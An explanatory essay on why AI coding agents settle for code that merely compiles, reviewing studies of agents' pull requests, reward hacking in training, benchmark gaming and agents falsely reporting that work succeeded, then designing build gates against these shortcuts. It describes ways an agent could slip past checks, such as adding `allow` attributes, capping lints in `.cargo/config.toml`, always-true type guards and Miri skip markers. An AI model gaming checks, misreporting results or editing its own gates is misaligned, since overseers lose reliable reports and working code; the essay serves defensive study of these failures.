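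That might still be a shortcut if the agent could have opened the right file. In two-thirds of the places where one tool used `Any`, Python's equivalent of `any`, the developer had written a different type, which suggests that a better annotation was often available. In the other third, the developer had presumably chosen `Any` too.

Session logs would be better evidence than finished pull requests. If an agent hit a compiler error and then added `any` at the same spot, the log would show what the edit was for, and a reviewer could then try the more precise type. The stubs in the Bun port are more convincing examples of shortcuts because they appeared while agents were fixing compiler errors.

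### Did reviewers accept more of the agents' requests?

Lee and colleagues report that projects accepted 45.8 per cent of agents' type-related pull requests but only 25.3 per cent of people's. They call this surprising because the agents added much more `any`, and suggest that projects may be accumulating technical debt unintentionally.

The same passage reports that projects rejected 42.6 per cent of the agents' requests but 2.6 per cent of people's. That leaves 72 per cent of the human requests and 12 per cent of the agents' without a decision. Among the requests with a decision, people had a much higher acceptance rate, at about 91 per cent against 52 per cent for agents.

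This recalculation assumes that "accepted" means merged, "rejected" means closed without merging, and everything else was still open. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) defines acceptance and rejection that way and leaves out open requests. Lee and colleagues give no definitions. The two teams obtained the AIDev dataset within a week of each other in October 2025. Nakashima and colleagues counted 6,149 closed requests among the 6,618 made by people, so at most about 7 per cent were open. If the same definitions applied to Lee and colleagues' figures, the open share among type-related requests would be about ten times as high, which would be odd.

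There are other signs of a data problem. The type study started with 5,080 human requests, almost exactly the number of merged human requests (5,081) that Ogenrwot and Businge found. If the team began with merged requests only, the true acceptance rate for people would be close to 100 per cent, and the 25.3 per cent would reflect missing records. The significance test's chi-squared of 27.52 and effect size of 0.32 also imply a sample of about 269 requests, but the study had 814. So the 91 per cent is no more dependable than the 25.3 per cent it corrects.

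Figures for AIDev as a whole are a safer guide:

| Who opened the request | Type-related requests accepted (Lee and colleagues) | All closed requests accepted (Nakashima and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 60.3% | 85.8% |
| Cursor | 50.6% | 74.6% |
| Claude Code | 50.0% | 71.3% |
| Devin | 42.4% | 55.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 33.0% | 55.0% |
| People | 25.3% | 82.6% |

The five agents rank in the same order in both columns, and only the human figure changes place. Copilot, which removed more uses of `any` than it added, had the lowest acceptance rate among the agents. It was also lowest across requests of every kind, so its rank here is weak evidence that removing `any` affects acceptance.

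Over all closed requests, the agents' combined merge rate works out at 77 per cent, below the 82.6 per cent for people. Codex, which made two-thirds of the requests, raises that average. In repositories with at least 500 stars, *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) counted 6,774 merged and 4,274 rejected agent requests, a merge rate of 61 per cent. *Will It Survive?* (2026) compared agents and people in the same 256 repositories, which had merged 76 per cent of people's requests and 50 per cent of agents', counting open requests in the total. These figures do not support the claim that reviewers are more lenient with agents.

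Acceptance is a poor measure of code quality. Nakashima and colleagues read the discussions of 654 rejected pull requests and found no explanation in 68 per cent of them. About a third of Devin's rejected requests were closed for inactivity, which Devin can do automatically. None of the reasons they list is specifically about type safety, so we can't tell from a merge whether the reviewer allowed an `any` or missed it.

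### Code that hides failures

An agent can also get past an error with well-typed code, as `found?.toUpperCase()` showed. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026) audited code for a wider class of such faults, in which a program continues after something has failed. In a typical case, the code catches an error while saving data but still returns the status "ok". The audit's rule-based scanner did not count `any`.

In a pilot with 100 human-written and 100 AI-written TypeScript files, the human code had 0.32 serious findings per file and the AI code had 0.15. A single file supplied 22 of the 32 human findings, and without it the human rate fell to 0.10. The human files also came from only six repositories. Parris then repeatedly drew six of the 55 agent repositories at random, and their average reached the corrected human rate in 51 per cent of the draws.

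A second comparison matched files by language and size and took no more than four from any repository. It included 317 TypeScript files on each side and reversed the earlier result, with 0.319 serious findings per AI-written file and 0.224 per human-written file. Parris considers this conclusive, which seems too strong. The gap is about 30 findings (101 against 71), and a single file in the pilot had contributed 22. The rate for AI-written code had also doubled between the two samples, although both came from AIDev. The matching makes the second result more credible, but the result is still weak evidence for the size of the difference.

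GitClear, which sells tools for measuring code, found a similar trend. Its analysis of 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026 showed 47 per cent more code that masks errors than in its base year, according to LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026). The measure includes catch blocks, stubs and operators like `?.`, many uses of which are correct. The rise came in the same years as AI adoption, but that doesn't show who wrote the code.

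### What happened after the merge

If agents' code contained many damaging shortcuts, projects might have to undo or rework more of it. In a study published in September 2026, Kraishan followed merged pull requests from the five agents and from people for 90 days, looking for reverts (later changes that undo them).

People's pull requests had a revert rate of 11.5 per cent. Codex's rate was about half that, at 6.1 per cent, and Devin's was higher, at 14.5 per cent. The rates for Copilot (12.5 per cent), Cursor (11.4) and Claude Code (10.5) were statistically indistinguishable from people's. Agents' requests were also less likely than people's to contain code matching a pattern for a security weakness, such as a password written into the source (2.9 per cent against 4.6). Claude Code was the exception at 9.5 per cent, but its requests were much larger.

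These results are evidence against the idea that agents' code is generally worse, but they are weak evidence about `any`, which Kraishan did not measure. Codex had the lowest revert rate and one of the highest ratios of `any` added to removed, but the two figures come from different samples. Ninety days may also be too short to catch the usual harm from `any`, which appears when somebody changes a type months later and the compiler no longer reports all the code that needs to change with it.

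To save on queries, Kraishan checked only the file that each request had changed most, and identified reverts by the wording of later commit messages. The count could therefore include messages about undoing somebody else's change to a busy file. The human requests all came from repositories that agents also used, but most of the 23,248 agent requests in the revert comparison must have come from other repositories.

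Another of the study's measures, later commits per changed line, favours large pull requests, because one that changes 500 lines needs ten times as many later commits as one that changes 50 to reach the same rate. Claude Code had a median of 0.5 later commits per hundred changed lines, against 5.3 for people.

### Suppression comments and newer agents

Suppression comments also bypass type checks, but a count of `any` misses them. In TypeScript, `// @ts-ignore` hides every compiler error on the next line, including errors introduced by later edits. `// @ts-expect-error` also hides them but causes an error once the line has none left to hide, so programmers find out when they can delete the comment. Either comment, placed above a plain `found.toUpperCase()`, would let the program compile and then fail exactly as before. Python's type checkers accept a similar comment, `# type: ignore`.

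*Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (2025) examined how developers suppress the warnings of four code analysers in Python, Java and JavaScript. There seems to be no comparable published count for coding agents. *AIDev* (2026) lists 711,923 file-level diffs from agents' commits that could be used for one, but comparing agents with people would again require fetching the human diffs.

Such a count would need the same care as a count of `any`. *AgenticTyper* (2026) describes a system that adds types to old projects and tells its agents to insert `@ts-expect-error` where they cannot fix an error without changing the program's behaviour. The agents add these comments because they were instructed to, and each comment marks a place where an unmarked change might have broken something.

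*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) has more recent data, reaching to March 2026. It used linters, tools that search code for likely mistakes, to check the code before and after each of 302,600 commits by AI assistants. Depending on the assistant, between 7.5 and 14.8 per cent of commits introduced at least one problem, and 22.7 per cent of the problems tracked were still there in the latest version of the project. It is hard to say whether these figures are high without matching ones for people. By default, linters also leave out warnings that are turned off by a comment in the code, so an agent that suppressed its warnings would look better on this measure.

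AIDev's pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, and the mix of agents has changed since then. Claude Code opened only 459 of the 33,596 requests by agents. By May 2026, Amplifying's *TypeScript Coding Agents* found marks left by agents on 21.7 per cent of all TypeScript pull requests in public repositories, about 806,000 of them, with more from Claude Code than from any other agent.

The instructions have also changed. OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* tells the model to make sure its changes always pass the build and the type check, and to use proper types instead of unnecessary casts such as `as any`. An agent that follows both instructions has to fix the type error, so a ratio measured on Codex as it was in 2025 may no longer hold.

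## Why a passing build becomes the agent's goal

A coding agent might stop at a passing build for several reasons, all of which can be true at once. The model may be able to write the proper type and only need to be told, which is what a ban on `as any` in its instructions assumes. Training may have rewarded it for passing automatic checks, or the code it learned from may contain the same shortcuts. The proper repair may also need edits in ten files while the shortcut needs one line. These causes call for different remedies. A missing instruction takes a minute to add, but a model that cannot manage the ten-file repair needs better tools or a smaller task.

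### What the instruction leaves out

If someone asks only for code that compiles, as Sumner did shortly before Bun's agents began writing stubs, the agent has to work out what else matters. A request to pass the tests has the same weakness. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has twice compared test results with reviewers' verdicts.

In August 2025, METR gave 18 issues from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours to resolve each. METR told the agent to implement each issue in full but did not show it the maintainers' tests. The agent's work passed those tests 38 per cent of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the patches and found that none was ready to merge.

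Eleven of the 15 had failed the tests, so their rejection is no surprise. The other four passed, but all of them lacked adequate tests of their own, three had formatting or type problems, three had inadequate documentation, and one got the core function wrong. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish each of the four.

For a larger study in March, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, along with 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They approved only 68 per cent of the human patches. After adjusting for that rate, METR concluded that maintainers would reject about half of the agents' patches that pass the tests. The rejected patches had poor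 style, broke other code or did not fix the problem.

METR does not take this as a limit on what the models can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better prompts would probably resolve many of the remaining problems.

Tests can also reject valid patches. OpenAI points out that the tests in a pull request may be too strict for a benchmark, because their author wrote them to check one particular change. METR looked for this by showing maintainers 31 failed patches covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue.

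Models are improving, but they still often miss a standard that they have been given in writing. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), from Cognition, the company that makes Devin, describes a benchmark of 150 tasks built with the maintainers of 36 open-source projects. Each task comes with the project's guidelines on tests, linting and style. A patch scores zero if it has any fault that would make a maintainer refuse it, and otherwise earns points for quality. In June, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8 per cent on the full set and 13.4 per cent on the 50 hardest tasks. By September, Claude Fable 5 had reached 64.9 per cent on a revised version of the full set, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its successor, Fable 5.1.

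One of the benchmark's tasks is to add a function that prints every warning in a C++ program. When a warning ran to several lines, Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and printed the rest straight to the error stream. The output is the same today, but if somebody later changes where the function writes, those warnings will be split between two places. The benchmark fails this patch, but it generally counts type safety toward quality points, so a patch with a stray `any` could still pass.

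Fable 5.1 scored 63.6 per cent, slightly below Fable 5, because it did more than the minimum. At high effort settings, it made small unrequested edits, such as adding a comment in a neighbouring file, and the benchmark fails any patch that goes outside the task. Instructing it to be brief reduced these edits.

*Babysitting the Agent* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes 56 failures logged during two weeks of building a social app with Claude models. In about half of them, the agent had reported that something worked when it did not. In one redesign, the back end compiled and all 543 end-to-end tests passed, but the live page had a black rectangle instead of a banner and cards that did not respond to clicks. Because the log covers only failures, it doesn't measure how often the agent's reports were right. Meiklejohn added 52 automatic checks during the two weeks, but the share of false reports hardly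 changed because each check caught only one kind of mistake.

### What training rewards

Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, an automatic check scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. Tests are convenient checks because running them takes no human judgement. But if a hard-coded answer passes, training reinforces hard-coding too, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

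*SpecBench* (2026) cites two experiments on how this starts. In Thaman's experiment, reinforcement learning raised the rate of such exploits from 0.6 to 13.9 per cent. Khalifa and colleagues first trained a model on worked examples, 1 per cent of which contained cheating, and that was enough to cause severe hacking once reinforcement learning began.

Luo, Luu and colleagues at Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations, audited 3,810 passing benchmark runs to see how the behaviour has changed across model generations (*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, 2026). They used language models to check each run for evidence that the agent had knowingly got round the task, for example by obtaining an answer it was supposed to work out. The table gives the share of passed tasks on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks from real projects, that had at least one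 such run.

| Developer | Earliest model | Highest rate | Newest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% of 49 tasks | Fable 5: 73% of 49 | Fable 5.1: 11% of 36 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% of 104 tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% of 104 | GPT-6 Astra: 0% of 96 |

For a while, more capable models gamed this benchmark more often, but then the rate fell sharply at both companies. Luo and colleagues did not standardise the conditions of the runs, so differences in setup may explain part of the change. The rate also varies greatly between benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was only 13 per cent. Luo and colleagues also cite an earlier audit in which OpenAI's o3 hacked 30.4 per cent of its runs on one benchmark and 0.7 per cent on another, possibly because it could see the scoring code in the first.

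An earlier benchmark, *EvilGenie* (2025), also found a decline in gaming among Anthropic's reasoning models. It found far more gaming on ambiguous problems than on clear ones, which suggests that vague tasks encourage it, although only nine problems were ambiguous.

Anthropic's training records also show a fall in rewarded cheating. In a large group of coding environments, the model behind Fable 5.1 earned a reward by cheating in about 0.06 per cent of episodes, against 0.12 to 0.44 per cent for earlier Claude models. Every model compared tried to cheat much more often, in roughly 20 to 28 per cent of episodes. An agent that tries to cheat, fails and then solves the problem honestly still earns the reward, so training may do little to discourage the attempt.

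Anthropic also measured how often the model reasoned about a grader when the prompt had not mentioned one. The model did this in most of the longer coding episodes at the start of reinforcement learning, and the rate barely rose after that, so this stage of training did not create the habit. Anthropic believes that most of these cases involve no gaming, but they show the model working towards a check that nobody had told it about.

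Developers sometimes reward the wrong behaviour without noticing. Anthropic found that about half of its training environments for desktop tasks either rewarded unintended workarounds or left room for them. The model then used such workarounds in about 15 per cent of runs on new desktop tasks. Anthropic had tested the environments beforehand, but the older models it used were not capable enough to find some of the workarounds. It has removed the affected environments from future training.

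These figures all concern tests and answers, not clones, wrappers or unsafe blocks. A compiler is also an automatic check, so it is reasonable to expect the same effect, though its size could be quite different. A direct experiment would train two copies of a model, rewarding one for Rust that compiles and the other for Rust that compiles without new escape hatches, then compare their code.

### Habits in the training code

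A model might write `clone` just because people do. Newcomers to Rust overuse it, and the compiler suggests it for some errors. Tutorials often call `unwrap`, reasonably, to keep an example short, but the same call is risky in a server. A model trained on thousands of such pages could produce the same code without any reward for compiling.

The evidence that models copy habits from training data is mostly indirect. GPT-5.2 wrote far more unsafe code when it translated from C source than when it worked from a description of the program, so models clearly copy the style of code in front of them. This is weaker evidence that they copy habits from training data. The closest to direct evidence is the experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, which suggests that a few bad examples can matter if later training rewards the same behaviour.

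If habit alone explained the shortcuts, they would appear in first drafts, before the compiler had reported anything, and about as often as in human code. The nine-to-one difference in added `any` types between agents and people does not fit the prediction about frequency, but that comparison has faults, so it is not strong evidence against this explanation.

### One line against ten files

In the inventory example, changing `note` to take only the log would have meant editing every caller, while cloning the list took one word. Real repairs in Rust can be much larger. In *Evaluating and Improving Automated Repository-Level Rust Issue Resolution with LLM-based Agents*, Xiang, He and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark Rust-SWE-bench from 500 resolved issues in 34 Rust projects. The developers' fixes edited 9.8 files and 140 lines on average, compared with 1.25 files and 14 lines in SWE-bench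 Verified, a similar collection in Python. A few huge changes raise the Rust averages, but even the median fix edits four files.

Xiang and colleagues tested four agents with four models each. The best combination, OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, resolved 21.2 per cent of the issues. They also built an agent, RustForger, which sets up a clean project in which to reproduce the bug and can trace the calls between functions. It resolved 28.6 per cent with the same model, so better tools made up for some of what had looked like a lack of skill.

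Those scores are outdated because the models date from 2024 and 2025. In September 2026, Fable 5.1 solved 89.1 per cent of SWE-bench Multilingual's 300 tasks, which cover nine languages and include 43 tasks in Rust. It averaged 0.57 out of 1 on FrontierSWE v2, whose tasks include porting a large physics package from Fortran to Rust. The strongest models often work for nearly 20 hours on one of those tasks. Inability is therefore a much weaker explanation for shortcuts in routine Rust fixes than it was in 2025, though it may still explain shortcuts in very large changes.

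About 44 per cent of the compiler errors in Rust-SWE-bench came from mistakes about the project's structure, such as importing something that did not exist or using a name that was not in scope. Another 33 per cent came from mistakes with types and traits, such as calling a method that a type does not have. Xiang and colleagues list the 13 most common error codes, and none of them comes from the borrow checker. The rarest code on the list made up 1.2 per cent of errors, so each borrow-checker code was presumably rarer than that.

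This finding is a useful correction to the focus on clones and unsafe blocks, because neither helps with a missing import. It probably understates borrow errors, though, because the compiler checks borrows only after it has resolved names and types, so an earlier error can hide a later one. Many of the errors also came from code that agents wrote to reproduce a bug, rather than from the fix itself.

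Xiang and colleagues compared agents by the size of their edits, though they did not count shortcuts. Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence of steps, typically changed about 15 lines in a single file. Counting only patches of up to 15 lines, Agentless resolved 43 issues and OpenHands resolved 48. Counting patches of up to 150 lines, Agentless resolved 57 and OpenHands resolved 105. An agent that keeps its edits small therefore falls far behind only on large problems.

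Difficulty also seems to trigger deliberate gaming. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found that agents rarely tried to obtain the answer on easy tasks and did so mostly on the hardest ones, and attributed these attempts to a shortcut learned in training. The two explanations are compatible, since agents could learn the behaviour in training and resort to it when honest work stalls.

### Does Rust that compiles work?

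OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman wrote in January 2026 that Rust is a perfect language for agents because "if it compiles it's ~correct". If that were true, agents would do little harm by stopping when the build passes.

Matsakis quotes the remark and sees some truth in it. Programmers have long felt the same way about other strictly typed languages, such as OCaml and Haskell. Rust's checks go well beyond catching misspelt field names. Ownership, for example, ensures that a program closes a network connection when it has finished using it. Matsakis argues that such checks keep agents on track, and that tests alone do not. In his experience, an agent's program often handles the first few tests well and then fails the next one in a bizarre way, because the agent misunderstood the logic he wanted.

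But Matsakis also argues that types have limits. Adapting Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show bugs but never their absence, he says types can show the absence of certain bugs, "but not the presence of correctness". A type checker applies a fixed set of rules, which don't cover most of what the user wanted.

A conference talk published by AI Engineer makes a narrower case for Rust, based partly on its lack of `any`. Rust also represents a possibly missing value as an `Option`, which code must handle before using the content. An editor's note beside the talk adds, however, that a call to `unwrap` is enough to satisfy the compiler.

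Matsakis has the stronger argument. Brockman's rule works best when the author responds to each compiler error by fixing the design, since a design that satisfies the borrow checker is often sound in other ways. It works much less well when the author accepts any edit that compiles. When Liu and colleagues let a small model stop as soon as its translation from C compiled, about half of the programs were wrong. A current model would surely do better, but the compiler would still accept the code that loses the `flagged` changes in the inventory example, whichever model wrote it.

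### Telling inability from preference

Suppose an agent clones a long list to get past a borrow error. A researcher can test whether it could have done better by running the same model on the same task several times with an added instruction not to use clones, wrappers or unsafe code, and to report the problem if there is no other way. If the agent now borrows two fields separately, it was already able to make that repair. If it reports failure or never gets the code to compile, it probably couldn't. It might also take another shortcut, such as deleting the feature, in which case the instruction hasn't solved the problem.

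Similar comparisons can test the other explanations:

| Possible cause | Comparison to make | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewards | The same model before and after reinforcement learning | Shortcuts become more common |
| Habits from code | First drafts, before any compiler error | The shortcuts are already there |
| Size of the repair | The same task, with a list of the functions to change | The agent makes the proper repair only with the list |

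Anthropic tested how changing the instructions affects hacking on coding problems that have no valid solution. *Reward Hacking* summarises the results, which come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. Telling Mythos Preview not to hack lowered the share of problems it hacked from 37.5 to 20 per cent. The same change lowered the older Opus 4.6's rate from 45 to 37.5 per cent.

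Inability cannot explain those hacks, because an agent can always report that a problem is impossible. The missing instruction accounts for nearly half of them in Mythos Preview but only a sixth in Opus 4.6. On impossible desktop tasks, Opus 4.6 hacked more often with the instruction (31.6 per cent) than without it (24 per cent). A clear rule seems to work better on newer models, but it does not remove the behaviour entirely.

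The translation of picoc is closer to the compiler errors discussed here. The agent removed nearly all of the unsafe blocks after one firm instruction, so few of them were there because it couldn't write safe code.

The audit by Luo and colleagues gives a rough idea of how the cases divide between the two causes. Fable 5 passed 36 SWE-bench Pro tasks by gaming them. Fable 5.1, which gamed far less, failed 12 of those 36, which suggests that it could not solve them honestly. It still passed the other 24, at least 20 of them without a confirmed violation. At OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol gamed 71 tasks, while GPT-6 Astra gamed none and passed only eight fewer tasks overall. The newer models are also more capable, so some of the tasks they solved honestly may have been too hard for their predecessors. A fairer test would give Fable 5 the same tasks again with the opportunities for gaming removed.

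## Build settings that refuse the shortcuts

In Anthropic's tests, telling a model not to cheat usually made it cheat less often but never stopped it entirely. A build setting can block a construct regardless of the agent's instructions or whether it follows them, but each setting covers only certain constructs.

An imagined warehouse system has a Rust service and a TypeScript client that shows stock levels in a browser. The service has two crates. `stock` contains the inventory code and needs no unsafe code, while `scanner` needs some because it calls a C library that drives a barcode reader.

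### Forbidding or denying unsafe code

The Rust compiler has a lint (an automatic check whose severity the programmer can set) called `unsafe_code`, which is off by default. Rust's *Lint Levels* describes two levels, `deny` and `forbid`, that turn a lint's reports into errors. Code can override `deny` at a chosen spot, but not `forbid`.

The difference matters when an agent can write the exception itself. Suppose `stock` only denies unsafe code and an agent uses the raw-pointer version of `check`. The build fails, but one more line makes it pass:

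```rust
#[allow(unsafe_code)]
fn check(&mut self) {
```

Under `forbid`, the added line is also an error. The agent then has to remove the raw pointer or change a setting outside the function.

A team can set the ban for a whole workspace, a group of crates that build together, in the file `Cargo.toml`:

```toml
[workspace.lints.rust]
unsafe_code = "forbid"
```

Each crate must opt in with `workspace = true` under its own `[lints]` heading, as an example on Rustmax shows. If an agent creates a crate without this setting, the ban doesn't apply to that crate, so the gate should also check every crate for it.

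`scanner` needs its own settings, with `deny` in place of `forbid`. Each exception can then use `expect`:

```rust
#[expect(unsafe_code, reason = "the barcode driver is a C library")]
fn read_barcode() -> u32 {
    // SAFETY: `scan` takes no arguments and may run on any thread.
    unsafe { scan() }
}
```

Like TypeScript's `@ts-expect-error`, `expect` produces a warning once there is nothing left to suppress. But it covers the whole function, so an agent could add a second unsafe block to `read_barcode` without needing a new exception.

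Neither level applies to the crate's dependencies. Cargo, Rust's build tool, silences lints when it compiles dependencies, which disables even a library's own `forbid`. An agent could therefore comply with the ban in `stock` and still use unsafe code by adding a library that contains it, so somebody should review new dependencies.

### Comments, clones, mutexes and stubs

Clippy, Rust's official linter, has lints for several other constructs. A team has to turn on the lints below individually. They run only under `cargo clippy`, so a gate that runs only `cargo build` skips them.

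| Clippy lint | What it rejects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| `undocumented_unsafe_blocks` | An unsafe block without a `SAFETY` comment | A comment that is wrong or out of date |
| `redundant_clone` | Some clones whose original the code never uses again | The cloned list in `check`, because the inventory still needs the original |
| `mutex_atomic`, `mutex_integer` | A `Mutex` around a true-or-false value or a number, where an atomic type would do | An `Arc<Mutex<Vec<String>>>` in a single-threaded program |
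| `todo`, `unimplemented` | The two stub macros | A comment or a made-up value in place of the real code |
| `allow_attributes`, `allow_attributes_without_reason` | Exceptions that use `allow`, and exceptions without a reason | A bad reason |

The last two lints should be set to `forbid`, or an agent could switch them off before adding other exceptions. Treating all warnings as errors also helps. For example, if an agent replaces the only call to `note` with a comment, the compiler's unused-method warning stops the build.

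A safety comment is useful to a reviewer, but the lint checks only that the comment exists. In the raw-pointer version of `check`, an agent could truthfully write that `note` never changes the list. If someone later extends `note` to place orders, the comment becomes false but the lint still passes.

Clones are harder to police. thailint's *Clone Abuse Linter*, a third-party tool, looks for clones in loops, clones of clones, and clones whose original goes unused. Going by its documentation, it would flag `for item in &self.items.clone()`, even though that clone runs once per call, not once per item. Moving the clone to a line above the loop would get past all three rules. The tool would also flag a loop that clones the names of the few low items, even though cloning them is the right fix when `note` has to add items.

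One of thailint's examples shows the same weakness. It replaces a loop that clones each user's name with a call to `map` that also clones each name. The code makes just as many copies, but the rule no longer applies because there is no `for` loop. The tool also reports no violations if its Rust parser is missing, so a badly installed copy would pass all code. Its reports are useful hints for a reviewer but a poor reason to block a merge.

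### Checks for the TypeScript client

The client's gate runs the TypeScript compiler and ESLint, a JavaScript linter, with the typescript-eslint rules. With the `strict` option on, the compiler reports values that may be missing and values whose type it cannot infer. It still accepts an explicit `any`, so the gate also needs the lint rules.

| Rule | What it rejects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
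| `no-explicit-any` | `found as any` | An `any` from elsewhere, such as the result of `JSON.parse` |
| `no-unsafe-type-assertion` | `found as string` | A type-checking function that always returns true |
| `no-non-null-assertion` | `found!` | `found?.toUpperCase()`, which may print "undefined" |
| `ban-ts-comment` | `@ts-ignore` | `@ts-expect-error` with a short description |

A family of rules whose names begin with `no-unsafe-` covers most uses of an `any` that comes from elsewhere. The type-checking function is a subtler problem. TypeScript lets a programmer declare that a function tests whether a value is a `User`, and it accepts the function's answer without checking the test. An agent could write this:

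```ts
function isUser(value: unknown): value is User {
  return true;
}
```

The function contains no `any`, assertion or suppression comment, and it passes all four rules. A test that calls it with an invalid value would catch the fault.

ESLint normally lets a comment switch off a rule for one line. Setting `noInlineConfig` makes it ignore such comments, which has much the same effect as `forbid` in Rust. Legitimate exceptions, such as using `any` in a generic constraint that accepts any function, then have to go in the configuration file.

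### Who can change the settings

All these rules are in ordinary text files, and an agent that can edit the code can usually edit them too. Changing `forbid` to `allow` takes one word. A less obvious edit adds two lines to `.cargo/config.toml`:

```toml
[build]
rustflags = ["--cap-lints", "warn"]
```

This caps every lint at a warning. According to Rust's documentation, the cap overrides both `deny` and `forbid`, so `stock` could contain unsafe code again while `Cargo.toml` still appeared to ban it.

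On GitHub, a `CODEOWNERS` file can assign these settings to particular people, and the project can require their approval before a merge. The file should cover the Cargo files, the TypeScript and ESLint settings, the scripts that run the gate, and `CODEOWNERS` itself. An agent can still propose a rule change, sometimes for a good reason, but a person has to approve it as a rule change. Without that requirement, the change could easily go unnoticed in a pull request about something else.

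### What Miri checks and what it misses

The gate can also run Rust's tests under Miri. Miri takes an intermediate form that the compiler produces before machine code, made up of simple assignments, jumps and function calls, and carries it out one statement at a time. Jung, Kimock and colleagues (2026), in *Miri*, explain what it tracks along the way:

1. It numbers each block of memory that the program requests.
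2. It records which block each pointer came from.
3. It records which bytes the program has initialised.
4. At each read or write, it checks that the pointer's block still exists and that the access stays inside it. It also checks that values are valid for their types, so a `bool` must be 0 or 1.

Suppose `stock` still allowed unsafe code and contained the raw-pointer loop and the version of `note` that places orders. If a test makes hammers run low, the new order moves the list to a new block. When the loop reads the next item, its pointer still has the old block's number, so Miri stops there and reports where the program allocated and freed that block. An ordinary test run might pass.

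In the simple test, the loop never reads the old block, so Miri has nothing to report.

Miri is also slow. On a small benchmark that fills a list and adds one to each number, it took 3,000 to 7,000 times as long as native code compiled without optimisation. At that rate, tests that normally take a tenth of a second would take 5 to 12 minutes. Many projects therefore shorten their longest tests when they run them under Miri.

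Jung and colleagues tried Miri on the test suites of about 59,000 published crates. Of 1.57 million tests, 70.3 per cent passed. Miri found undefined behaviour in 7.8 per cent of the crates, and another 21.7 per cent needed an operation it doesn't support, often a call into a C library. The lack of support for C calls is a problem for `scanner`, whose unsafe code exists to call C. The team could replace the driver with a Rust imitation when running the tests under Miri, but that would test only the Rust side. According to *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026), Miri has an experimental mode that runs foreign code, but it doesn't apply its Rust rules inside that code.

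Programs with several threads may behave differently from run to run, and each Miri run checks only one possible order of events. In one small program with a data race, Miri found the race in about 90 per cent of runs with different random seeds. In another, where one thread could see a second thread's writes in the wrong order, it found the failure in only about 25 per cent. Miri's many-seeds option tries 64 seeds by default, which improves the chance of finding such bugs but does not cover every order.

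Passing every test under Miri would not prove soundness, because Miri executes only the callers in the tests. *Yuga* (2023) tested Miri on 27 artificial bugs in lifetime annotations. Miri detected all 27 when the researchers supplied code that triggered them, and none without it. Detecting Bun's `PathString` bug with Miri also required a test that triggered it.

*Miri*, the official guide to Rust's Miri tool, shows how to mark a test so that Miri skips it. The marker is legitimate for a test that needs a network, which Miri doesn't support. But an agent could also put it on a test that Miri had correctly failed, so the project should count these markers along with its other exceptions.

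### A gate that counts exceptions

Few existing projects could ban all these constructs at once. Suppose the warehouse code already has 40 exceptions, including unsafe blocks, suppressed lints and tests that Miri skips. The team records that number, and the gate recounts the exceptions for each proposed change. A change passes if the total is no higher than 40.

A codebase is at its limit of 40 exceptions when an agent submits a change that adds three and removes one. This would bring the total to 42, so the gate rejects the change. If a later change removes two exceptions and adds none, it passes and the limit drops to 38. If the limit stayed at 40, another change could add two exceptions back.

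A rule about the total still permits swaps. An agent could remove a harmless exception for a test helper and add an unsafe block to the main loop, leaving the total at 40. A stricter rule requires approval for every new exception, even if the total falls:

| Change | New total | Rule: the total may not rise | Rule: every addition needs approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 3, removes 1 | 42 | Rejected | Needs approval for 3 |
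| Adds 1, removes 1 | 40 | Accepted | Needs approval for 1 |
| Removes 2 | 38 | Accepted | Accepted |

The stricter rule is better for agents' changes, because an agent can easily make room for a new exception under a limit by deleting an unrelated one. But the stricter rule takes more of the owners' time, so a project with hundreds of changes a week may prefer to apply it only to unsafe code and limit only the total number of exceptions for everything else.

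ESLint can partly do this for its own rules by recording how many times each file already breaks each rule and reporting an error if a file exceeds its recorded count for any rule. It therefore catches an agent that fixes a violation in one file and adds another of the same rule to a different file, but not one that does both in the same file.

The gate also needs to define what counts as one exception. Counting the lines or operations inside unsafe blocks, as ENCRUST did, stops an agent from merging blocks to make room under the limit. The counter should also parse the code instead of searching the text, so that the word `unsafe` in a comment doesn't count.

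### When a ban moves the problem

If the build settings forbid unsafe code, an agent that hits a borrow error may clone the data, add a lock or store an item's index. Any of these can be a good repair. For instance, Bun's guide recommended storing an index in place of a raw pointer, though a stored index can go out of date just as a pointer can.

Suppose the inventory lists hammers, saws, drills and nails, in that order, and only the drills are low. The program finds the low item, removes the discontinued hammers and then records a delivery of drills:

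```rust
let low = inv.items.iter().position(|i| i.count < 5).unwrap();
inv.items.remove(0);
inv.items[low].count += 20;
```

`low` is 2, because Rust counts positions from 0. Once the hammers are gone, position 2 holds the nails, so the program adds the 20 drills to the nails. If the list had ended with the drills, position 2 would no longer exist and the program would panic.

The compiler would reject the call to `remove` if the code kept a mutable reference to the drills instead of their position. But the position is a `usize`, which borrows nothing. The code contains no `unsafe`, and Miri reports no error because the nails are a valid item. This is better than reading freed memory, but the program still changes the wrong record, possibly without any sign of failure.

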